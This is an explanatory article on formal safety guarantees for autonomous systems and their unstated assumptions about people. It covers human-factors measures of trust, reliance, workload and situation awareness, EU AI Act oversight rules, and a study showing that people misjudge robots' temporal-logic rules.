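# Formal safety guarantees and the people who use autonomous systems

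## What a formal guarantee promises and what it leaves to people

A formal guarantee is a proof or mathematical bound showing that a system meets its specification whenever stated assumptions hold. The specification is a precise statement, often in logic, of what the system must and must not do. Researchers increasingly seek such guarantees for autonomous systems, machines that sense, decide and act with little or no human supervision. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of an international workshop, describes eleven examples, including a robotic arm that grasps space debris, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and a robot assistant for the home.

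Engineers can get a guarantee in several ways. In model checking, a program searches a simplified model of the system for reachable states that break a rule. In theorem proving, people and software build a logical derivation. Runtime verification checks the rules while the machine is working. All three methods need a specification, and many specifications follow what Farrell and colleagues call the assumption/guarantee style, in which some properties of the system are guaranteed as long as other properties hold. Some of these assumptions are about people, such as a pilot who reacts in time or a driver who is ready to take the wheel. The proof does not show whether people behave that way, which is an empirical question.

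### A robot and a marked zone

In a hypothetical warehouse, a delivery robot carries parcels while forklifts work inside a zone bounded by yellow tape. The robot's specification has one requirement, that every part of the robot is outside the zone at every moment. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is □¬inside, which reads "always, not inside".

The controller's only rule is to brake as soon as the measured distance to the zone falls to 1.5 metres. To prove that the robot stops before reaching the zone, suppose the measurement is wrong by at most 5 centimetres, so the true distance when the rule triggers is at least 1.45 metres. The brakes take up to 0.2 seconds to engage, and at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second the robot covers at most 0.30 metres in that time. If the brakes then slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second, it needs at most 1.5² /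 (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres more. The total is at most 1.425 metres, so the robot stops at least 2.5 centimetres before the zone.

Nearly every number in the guarantee is an assumption. The one about the brakes may be false on a wet floor. The robot must also start its shift far enough from the zone. It measures its distance to the zone on its map, so the map must match the tape that marks the zone. When the forklifts move to another bay and a worker moves the tape, the guarantee depends on that worker also updating the map.

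Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the general logic into one line. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which is true of a model m and the data x used to build or check it, from an operational guarantee G, which is true of a real system w in a real environment e. The assumption A connects them:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and u stands for the whole combination of system, environment, model and data. If the model satisfies the guarantee and the assumption holds, the real robot stays out of the zone. If the assumption fails, the robot may still stay out, but the proof no longer ensures it.

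Statistical guarantees have the same structure with probabilities inside. Suppose the robot finds the tape with a camera and a neural network. Nobody can prove that it will always see the tape, but a bound may still be available, and Li and colleagues recommend stating it in this form:

Pr over data collection [ Pr over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

If an engineer repeated the data collection many times with α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the resulting robots would have at least a 99.9% chance of staying out on any given run. Such a bound typically assumes that the runs in the warehouse resemble the data. A worker who replaces yellow tape with orange may break that assumption without knowing it exists.

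### Verification, validation and unsafe requirements

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, and the braking argument is a small part of it. Validation shows that the specification, and the system built to it, match what people need. The robot can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, it could stop just short of the zone, as proved, but in front of the door that forklift drivers would use in a fire. It would still meet its one-line specification, which doesn't include the door.

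Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (2020) that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Among the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen in 40 years, she recalls none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. One of her examples is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe on that launcher. Engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, causing an explosion and the loss of a satellite. She says that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and that nobody has a complete discrete mathematical model of a complex physical system.

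Her evidence is one investigator's experience, with no published count. There is probably also a selection effect, because safety-critical software is usually tested heavily before anyone relies on it, and the testing removes many of the coding errors that would otherwise turn up in accident reports. The record is therefore consistent with verification being well worth doing, but it suggests that the surviving errors are mostly in the requirements, where a proof cannot find them. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) adds that losses in which all the components work as designed are becoming more common and more important, but it appears on the website of the same MIT programme, so it is hardly independent support.

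### Four places where a person enters

Someone has to judge the specification, but that person need not be an expert. In the warehouse, it is the manager, who reads "every part of the robot is outside the zone" and may or may not think of the fire door. In one project that Farrell and colleagues describe, users of a household robot at the University of Hertfordshire could put together new behaviours for it themselves, with verification support from the researchers.

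People also have to act as the proof assumes. The worker with the tape must update the map. In another of the workshop's projects, a robot hands a table leg to a human partner only once the partner's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right. Aircraft collision warnings similarly depend on how fast pilots respond.

People also have to decide how far to rely on the system. A forklift driver who has heard that the robot cannot enter the zone may stop looking out for it. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that a rational person depends on a system only with evidence that its benefits far outweigh its risks, but forklift drivers seldom see that evidence. The judgement is hard even for specialists. DAISY, a decision-support system for hospital triage also discussed at the workshop, applies rules specified by clinicians and proposes diagnoses, but the clinician still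 has to decide how much weight to give each diagnosis.

Finally, people grant exceptions while the system runs. Suppose a pallet blocks the corridor, the robot stops and signals for help, and a supervisor lets it cut across a corner of the zone. The original proof does not cover that trip. If the supervisor grants such requests every day, the written specification no longer matches the rule in force.

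### How a small proved risk gets swamped

The law of total probability shows what these human conditions do to a guarantee:

risk = P(assumption holds) × residual risk + P(assumption fails) × P(harm given failure)

The proof bounds only the residual risk, which is the chance of harm when the assumption holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this risk is one in a million per shift, that the worker forgets to update the map on 3% of shifts, and that a wrong map leads to an injury on 1% of those shifts. Shifts with a correct map then add 0.97 × 0.000001, or about one in a million, to the total risk, and shifts with a wrong map add 0.03 × 0.01, or 300 in a million. The total is about 300 times the residual risk.

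| Invented case | Residual risk | Assumption fails | Harm given failure | Risk per million shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in a million | 3% | 1% | about 301 |
| Proved bound a thousand times tighter | 1 in a billion | 3% | 1% | about 300 |
| Worker forgets half as often | 1 in a million | 1.5% | 1% | about 151 |
| Drivers stop looking out for the robot | 1 in a million | 3% | 10% | about 3,001 |

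A much better proof would barely reduce the risk here, while a reminder on the worker's phone might halve it. The two terms would be equal only if the worker forgot on about one shift in 10,000. The last row matters too, because the quantities in the formula affect each other. When a robot keeps out of the zone for months, drivers stop watching for it, so they are less likely to get out of its way on the day the map is wrong.

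Leveson would object to relying heavily on such figures. In her experience, virtually every accident involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Her objection is fair if an engineer fills in the formula with guesses and certifies the result. The formula is more useful for showing which quantity dominates and therefore needs measuring. It covers harm only as the specification defines it, so a blocked fire door would not appear in any of the rows.

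### Trust, reliance and attention

Research on how people use automation is older than most of these proofs, and it distinguishes trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output or control. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with logs of what people did.

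Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. The word "calibration" also applies to confidence, where someone who is 90% sure should be right nine times in ten. Trust can also be more or less specific. A forklift driver with well-placed trust would be confident in the robot's braking, which has a proof behind it, and much less confident in its map, which depends on a colleague's memory.

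*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace these alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the warehouse installs a detector that catches 95% of wrong maps and gives a false alarm on 5% of the shifts when the map is right. If the map is wrong on 3% of shifts, 63% of all alarms are false, and the staff will soon start ignoring the alarms. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for the people left working with it, and it is an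 error made by designers and managers.

Trust, workload and situation awareness all influence reliance. Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task relative to what the person can give. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* page, following the human factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, describes situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. A driver can see the robot (perception) without realising that it is working from yesterday's map (comprehension).

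Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It produces errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects both novices and experts, and training or instructions do not prevent it. This is a problem for any safety argument that assumes people will stay alert because the manual tells them to.

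### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why these assumptions are so often the fragile part. She starts from a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate them by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, usually including watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

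An expert operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may perform like a beginner when taking over, because manual skill decays without use. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over in an emergency has no such time. An emergency is also likely to require unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less loaded than average.

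Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer is used because it can make decisions faster and with more information than a person, the person cannot check those decisions in real time.

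Bainbridge's paper draws on experience in process plants and cockpits, with no new experiment, and its argument is stronger for some systems than others. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. A warehouse robot that loses its position can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so the problem of a person having to take over remains. She also expects the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, to require the greatest investment in training. A proof that makes failures rarer therefore increases the need for training, because the people who back up the system get less practice.

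### How often researchers state assumptions about people

Engineers can test an assumption only after someone has written it down. Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and tagged each assumption with one or more of fourteen categories, applying 637 tags in total. Assumptions about the mathematical abstraction of the system received 35.5% of the tags, and assumptions about how well the model fits reality received 14.3%. Human behaviour was one of nine categories that each received less than 6%.

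The review groups human behaviour with faults, the environment and utility components (such as simulators) in a category that accounts for 19.0% of its 637 labels. The environment makes up 7.1% and utility components 10.0%, which leaves 1.9%, or about a dozen labels, for human behaviour and faults together.

The count covers only what authors wrote, so it doesn't show how many papers relied on unstated assumptions about people. Some of the systems may have had no human in the loop. Li and colleagues also excluded research on human interaction with such systems, where explicit assumptions about people would be most common. They warn that some assumptions under the broad abstraction tag may have belonged elsewhere. Still, stated conditions on human behaviour are nearly absent from these fields, which produce safety guarantees. Leveson similarly complains that people who use the term "cyber-physical"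 usually forget that the controller is often a human being.

The review ends with four recommendations, on starting conditions, sensing and perception, neural networks, and uncertainty. None is about users, but the advice on sensors applies easily to them too. The review advises stating the condition, then reporting how the guarantee changes as the condition loosens. For the warehouse, the condition might be that at least 9,999 times in 10,000, a worker updates the map within five minutes of moving the tape. The manager could then compare that figure with the robot's log.

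## How researchers measure understanding, trust and workload

Logs can show how quickly a worker updates the robot's map, but not whether the manager understood the rule about the zone or whether a forklift driver has any attention to spare, so researchers need other ways to measure these. Usability research is a natural starting point. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of ISO 9241, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use.

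Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. For a safety goal, one measure might be the share of unsafe rules that a reviewer catches. Efficiency relates the results to the resources people use, such as time and effort. It matters for safety because people are unlikely to repeat a two-day review each time the setup changes. Satisfaction is how well people's responses to the system meet their needs and expectations. It is only indirectly linked to safety, and higher satisfaction does not always mean a safer system. Drivers may switch off an alarm that irritates them, but they may also like a system because it never requires them to check anything.

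The standard treats avoidance of harm as a separate outcome, so a system can be usable and still be dangerous. The harm may also affect someone other than the user. ISO prefers "use error" to "user error" to avoid implying that the user is to blame. The term includes failures to act, such as forgetting to update the map.

*Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes using an AI tool for writing literature reviews. The tool required users to approve the AI's work at checkpoints. Participants rated its usability 3.78 out of 5 on average, and 35% also reported high trust in summaries that nobody had checked. That trust was somewhat higher among people who expected the tool to save them time. The survey didn't record whether anyone skipped the checking.

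### Understanding and confidence

The simplest measure of understanding is a comprehension test, a set of questions with known answers. A researcher might ask the warehouse manager whether the one-line rule lets the robot park in front of the fire door. The correct answer is yes. In a prediction test, the researcher describes a situation, such as a robot approaching tape that somebody moved an hour ago, and asks what the robot will do. Prediction tests are usually harder, because people can repeat a rule without seeing what follows from it.

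Both tests need well-chosen cases. If the rule and common sense agree on every question, a manager who ignores the rule and uses common sense will get full marks. Asking people whether they understood is easier, but it measures only whether they think they did.

Researchers can also ask how sure people are of each answer. If the manager reports 90% confidence in each of 20 answers and gets 14 right, the manager is overconfident by 20 percentage points. But good calibration doesn't make someone a useful reviewer. If half the rules on a test are unsafe, someone who answers by tossing a coin and always reports 50% confidence is well calibrated. Confidence ratings help a colleague decide what to double-check only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

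### Telling unsafe rules from safe ones

Suppose a reviewer judges 50 safe and 50 unsafe rules and flags those that seem unsafe. The reviewer flags 10 of the unsafe rules, which count as hits, and 1 of the safe rules, which counts as a false alarm. The hit rate is 10/50 = 0.20, and the false-alarm rate is 1/50 = 0.02.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the willingness to raise an alarm. In its standard form, each rule gives the reviewer some impression of danger. The impressions from safe rules and from unsafe rules form two bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer flags any rule whose impression exceeds a threshold. Two quantities describe the reviewer:

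d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.84 − (−2.05) = 1.21

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (−0.84 − 2.05) = 1.45

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and a value of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for people who are reluctant to flag, and a value of 1.45 indicates a very strong tendency to approve.

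A second reviewer flags 30 of the unsafe rules and 21 of the safe ones. Both reviewers judge 59 of the 100 rules correctly, but the second has a d′ of only 0.46 and almost no bias (c = −0.03). The first distinguishes safe from unsafe rules better, but approves 89 of the 100, including 40 that are unsafe.

Accuracy becomes even more misleading when unsafe rules are rare. If only 5 rules in 100 were unsafe, the first reviewer would be right about 94% of the time but would miss four out of five unsafe rules. Someone who approved every rule without reading it would be right 95% of the time.

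The two reviewers need different help. The model predicts that if the first reviewer moved their threshold to the midpoint, they would catch about 73% of the unsafe rules and flag about 27% of the safe ones, even with no improvement in skill. The second reviewer needs training or a better way of seeing what the rules mean. Affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a rule or proposal valid whether or not it is, would appear here as a high c. Experiments on robots' formal rules have to distinguish this bias from a failure to understand the rules.

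### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

People over-rely on a machine when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice, but neither figure shows whether the advice was right.

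In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided first on their own, then saw the advice and could change their minds. Suppose that someone goes through 100 yes-or-no decisions in this way, with these invented results:

| First decision | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

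The person agrees with the AI in 91 of the 100 cases and gets 79 right overall, up from 70 when working alone. They reject only 5 of the AI's 80 correct recommendations (6%), but they accept 16 of its 20 wrong ones (80%). The AI alone would have been right 80 times, so adding the person makes the result slightly worse.

In 10 of those 16 cases the person had already made the same mistake, so the advice did not mislead them. Two newer measures leave out cases in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the person is there to catch the system's errors, relative self-reliance is probably more important, because it covers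 the cases in which they knew the answer and could have prevented the error.

Asking participants to decide before they see the machine's advice may change how they behave. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance, and having to decide first probably has a similar effect. Many operators see the advice before they have formed a view. If deciding first does improve reliance, these experiments underestimate over-reliance at work.

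### Trust questionnaires

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. People rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", from 1 to 7. Seven express trust and five express distrust. Researchers often reverse the ratings for the five distrust statements and average all twelve into one score.

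The test had 1,485 participants, all living in the United States. Each watched one video of an AI that worked and one of an AI that failed. One video showed a self-driving car and the other showed a chatbot, in either order. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown.

People answered the trust statements consistently (an internal consistency of 0.94, where the maximum is 1), and the distrust statements too (0.88). Trust scores were much higher for the working systems. However, a statistical model in which all twelve answers reflect a single attitude fitted the data poorly. A model with separate trust and distrust fitted better, though it missed the usual threshold on one of the three main indices of fit. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so people with high trust usually, but not always, had low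 distrust. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should report two scores.

Part of the split may come from the wording, since the distrust score consists entirely of the negative statements. But wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust and only −0.17 with distrust, and two halves of a single scale should have given figures of similar size. The contrast between the videos was also crude, so a questionnaire that distinguishes a sensible chatbot from one that says the sky is brown may not distinguish a detector that misses 1% of wrong maps from one that misses 5%, which could be the difference that matters for safety.

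*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, describes a three-statement version of a trust scale that McGrath and colleagues developed in 2025. Its scores changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and predicted people's intention to rely on it. Three statements are few enough to repeat during a task, which would help because most studies measure trust only before or after people use a system, according to Scharowski's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Scharowski also warns against questionnaires that researchers write for a single study, or reword without testing them again, because their results are hard to compare.

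### Why stated trust and behaviour come apart

Scharowski describes the link between trust and reliance as probabilistic, meaning that trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. A lack of time can keep people from using automation they trust, and practical constraints can make them rely on a system they distrust. A forklift driver may have to work next to a robot despite distrusting it, and an operator may accept doubtful advice because checking it would take 20 minutes. Raees and Papangelis add that people can put high trust in a system because it agrees with them, and that such trust does not indicate what they will do when the system is wrong.

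A trust questionnaire also typically asks about the system in general, whereas reliance concerns a single decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. Its first experiment matched the two measures more closely by comparing the trust people reported after one problem with whether they switched to the AI's answer on the next.

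Recent data suggest a modest link between self-rated trust and reliance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recorded whether people approved of an expert's position before and after they talked to a conversational AI. In every version of the experiment, between 38% and 44% of participants moved from approval to rejection. People whose trust in the AI's competence was one standard deviation higher scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on reliance, with the other variables in the model held constant (standardised coefficient 0.209, p = 0.040). Self-rated trust is therefore a poor substitute for behaviour in a safety argument, and an engineer who needs the probability that drivers will keep watching the robot should measure how often they look.

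### Workload and situation awareness

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it on six scales from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 pairs of scales, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it. The ratings and weights below are an invented example for a supervisor who has just spent an hour handling requests from several robots.

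| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding and remembering | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | Bodily activity | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Performance | Success at the task (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 3 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 60 | 2 |
| Frustration | Irritation and stress | 55 | 1 |

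Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives 975, and dividing by 15 gives a workload score of 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 52.5, so readers need to know which version a study used. Researchers haven't agreed on a score above which a person is overloaded in either version. The supervisor also gives the ratings after the task, for the task as a whole. If they had 55 quiet minutes and then 5 frantic ones, a moderate score could hide the minutes in which they approved a dangerous exception.

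Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure situation awareness. The researcher stops a simulation at moments the participant can't anticipate, blanks the displays and asks about the situation. For a forklift driver, the questions might be where the robot is (perception), which map it is using (comprehension) and whether it will stop before the tape (projection). The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record. Suppose 12 drivers each go through four stops, giving 48 answers to each question, and 45 answers about the robot's position are right but only 20 about its map. The drivers are watching the robot without understanding what it will do, so a brighter warning light won't help.

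SAGAT's main advantage over a questionnaire is that it doesn't depend on people's opinion of their own awareness. A common objection is that the stops interrupt the task and may teach people what to watch for. The questions also test memory, whereas a driver who can find a fact at a glance may not need to remember it. The Situation Present Assessment Method deals with the memory problem by leaving the displays on and timing the answers. Neither method is practical with real forklifts in a working warehouse.

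### What each study design can show

The same instrument can give very different evidence depending on the setting in which people use it.

| Design and example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette: people read about a robo-advisor and rate their trust | Whether one change in a description changes stated attitudes | What the same people would do with their own money |
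| Online experiment: people judge a robot's rules on a website | Error rates and the causes of differences between randomly assigned groups | How trained staff perform when mistakes have consequences |
| Simulator: drivers take back control of a simulated car | Reaction times and attention in emergencies too dangerous to stage | Behaviour after months of uneventful use, or under real danger |
| Field records: radar tracks show how pilots moved after warnings | What people did at work, including rare events | What they saw or intended, or what caused the difference between two groups |
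| Think-aloud: a manager explains each rule while reading it | Where and how a misunderstanding arises | How common it is, or how fast people work in silence |

Most recent evidence on reliance comes from the weaker end of this range. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven of the studies simulated the AI. About half acknowledged that their participants lacked relevant expertise or had little at stake. Such experiments can show whether an interface changes behaviour at all, but their error rates are weak evidence of how often people would make errors in a hospital or a cockpit.

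Another common mistake is to treat a nonsignificant result from a small study as evidence of no difference. Suppose that 20 people review an unsafe rule with a new interface and 20 with an old one, and that 12 people in the first group and 8 in the second notice the problem. The difference of 20 percentage points isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.2). But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50 points, so the data are compatible with the new interface being slightly harmful or extremely useful.

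To show that two groups perform equally well, researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points and success rates near 50%, they would need about 1,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. The studies in the review had 309 participants on average. If a study of that size has four groups and each person gives one yes-or-no answer, it can reliably detect only differences of roughly 23 points or more. Collecting several answers from each person would help it detect smaller differences. The review lists showing people the AI's uncertainty under "no effect", but it is safer to read this as no effect that the study could detect.

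### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law already uses some of these concepts. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of possible automation bias.

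The article sets no test of understanding and no limit on over-reliance. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak target, given the earlier finding that training and instructions do not prevent it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. To measure over-reliance, an organisation could insert known errors into the system's output and count how many its overseers accept.

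None of these duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

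Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, will not apply directly to cars, aircraft or machinery. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists motor vehicles and civil aviation in Section B of Annex I, which covers products that stay under their own safety laws, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. For machinery, it must add health and safety requirements that reflect those of the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery rules, which the Commission has yet to extend, would therefore probably set the oversight duties for the maker of a warehouse robot.

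## Can people tell whether a robot's formal rules are safe?

Somebody has to decide that a robot's rules are the right ones before anyone proves that the robot obeys them. Experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, suggest that formal rules do not make this decision easy, at least for people who have only the rule and a map. Many researchers expect them to, because a formula has one exact meaning and often fits on a line or two.

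### How temporal logic states a rule

Researchers usually write such rules in temporal logic. Its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes a sequence of moments with a few operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| G x (or □x), "always" | x holds now and at every later moment | G ¬inside: the robot is never inside the zone |
| F x (or ◇x), "eventually" | x holds now or at some later moment | F docked: the robot docks at least once |
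| X x, "next" | x holds at the next moment | X braking: the robot is braking one moment from now |
| x U y, "until" | y holds at some moment, and x holds at every moment before that | docked U charged: the robot stays docked until its battery is charged, which does happen |

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time windows. G[0,12] x means x holds at every time from 0 to 12, and F[0,6] x means x holds at least once from 0 to 6. When one operator is inside another, the inner window is measured from the time the outer operator refers to.

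### A rule that looks safe

Suppose a robot plays capture the flag on a grid with five columns and five rows. It starts on its home square, (1,1), and the flag is on (5,1). An opponent stands still on (3,4) and catches the robot if it enters that square or any of the eight around it. At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring square in its row or column, or stays put. It picks up the flag by reaching the flag's square, and it wins if it brings the flag home by step 12 without getting caught. Its rule is:

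G[0,12] ¬caught ∧ F[0,6] flag ∧ F[0,12] home

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the rule requires that the opponent never catch the robot, that the robot reach the flag's square within 6 steps, and that it be at home within 12. The robot can obey this rule and still lose. It can go along the bottom row through (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1), reach the flag at step 4 and stay there until the game ends. It never goes near the opponent, it reaches the flag in time, and it was at home at step 0, which satisfies the last part of the rule.

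Putting the return trip inside the other condition fixes this:

G[0,12] ¬caught ∧ F[0,6] (flag ∧ F[0,6] home)

Now the six steps for getting home start when the robot is on the flag's square. A rule can also be too strict for any path to obey. If the first window were F[0,3], the robot would have only three steps to reach a flag that is four steps away.

A rule is valid here only if at least one path obeys it and every path that obeys it wins. Up to five choices at each of 12 steps give up to 5¹², or about 244 million, sequences of moves, so a reviewer has to reason about which paths the rule allows. Someone who pictures only the obvious path, out and back along the bottom row, will see a win under both the faulty rule and the repaired one.

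### People did worse than if they had approved everything

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 adults a task of this kind. They recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and by emailing formal methods research groups. After instruction and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 pairs of a map and a rule, drawn at random from 60. For each pair, they answered that the rule guarantees a win, that no path can obey it, or that a path can obey it and still lose. Participants earned $5 plus $0.67 for each right answer, and the best scorer got another $25.

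The rules came in three formats. Some were raw formulas. Others were text, with English words in place of the symbols and indentation to show the structure. The rest were decision trees, which machine learning researchers often regard as easy to interpret.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 rules correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give about 33%. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so someone approving every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant did.

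Siu and colleagues detected no effect of format on accuracy, although participants liked the text version best and several said it was closer to natural language. The text version had no unfamiliar symbols, so they can't be the whole problem, though the experiment may have missed a modest difference between formats. The rules contained 17 to 49 symbols, and errors rose slightly, but not significantly, with complexity.

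### Affirmation bias and confident experts

Accuracy depended strongly on whether the rule was valid. With valid rules, people gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones, by 0.82 standard deviations. With rules that allowed a loss, they gave more wrong answers than right ones, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to approve rules affirmation bias. Approving a bad rule is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, because it puts the bad rule into a robot rather than just wasting time.

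People may approve bad rules because they lean towards "yes", or because they look for a losing path and miss it. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants stopped once they had found one winning path. Signal detection analysis would not easily separate these explanations, since both make people miss faults more often than they reject sound rules. The remedies differ, though, because a warning that half the rules are faulty might correct a lean towards "yes" but would not help people work out where to look for the fault. Having three answers to choose from may also have exaggerated the gap, because a participant who saw that a rule was faulty could still choose the wrong fault.

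Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods, after the researchers lowered the self-ratings of people whose explanations showed that they had misunderstood the term. Familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). The familiar group was also very confident, about equally so when right and when wrong. The other 49 people were 0.12 standard deviations more confident when right, a difference too small to be of practical use. Thirteen people are too few to show that experts' confidence is unrelated to whether they are right, and Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods experts rarely practise checking rules by hand.

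### Twenty-five papers and no test on people

In the same paper, Siu and colleagues examined how researchers support the claim that temporal logic is interpretable. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic along with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

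The search used one database and one query, so it will have missed some papers, and the count excludes research that studied comprehension without making the claim. But a result of zero out of 25 is hard to explain by which papers the search happened to miss. Siu and colleagues quote one condition from this literature, G[470,491](z < 1.69). People can learn to read it as "z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491". It is much harder to work out what a robot might do while obeying it and the other conditions in the formula. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with being interpretable to humans.

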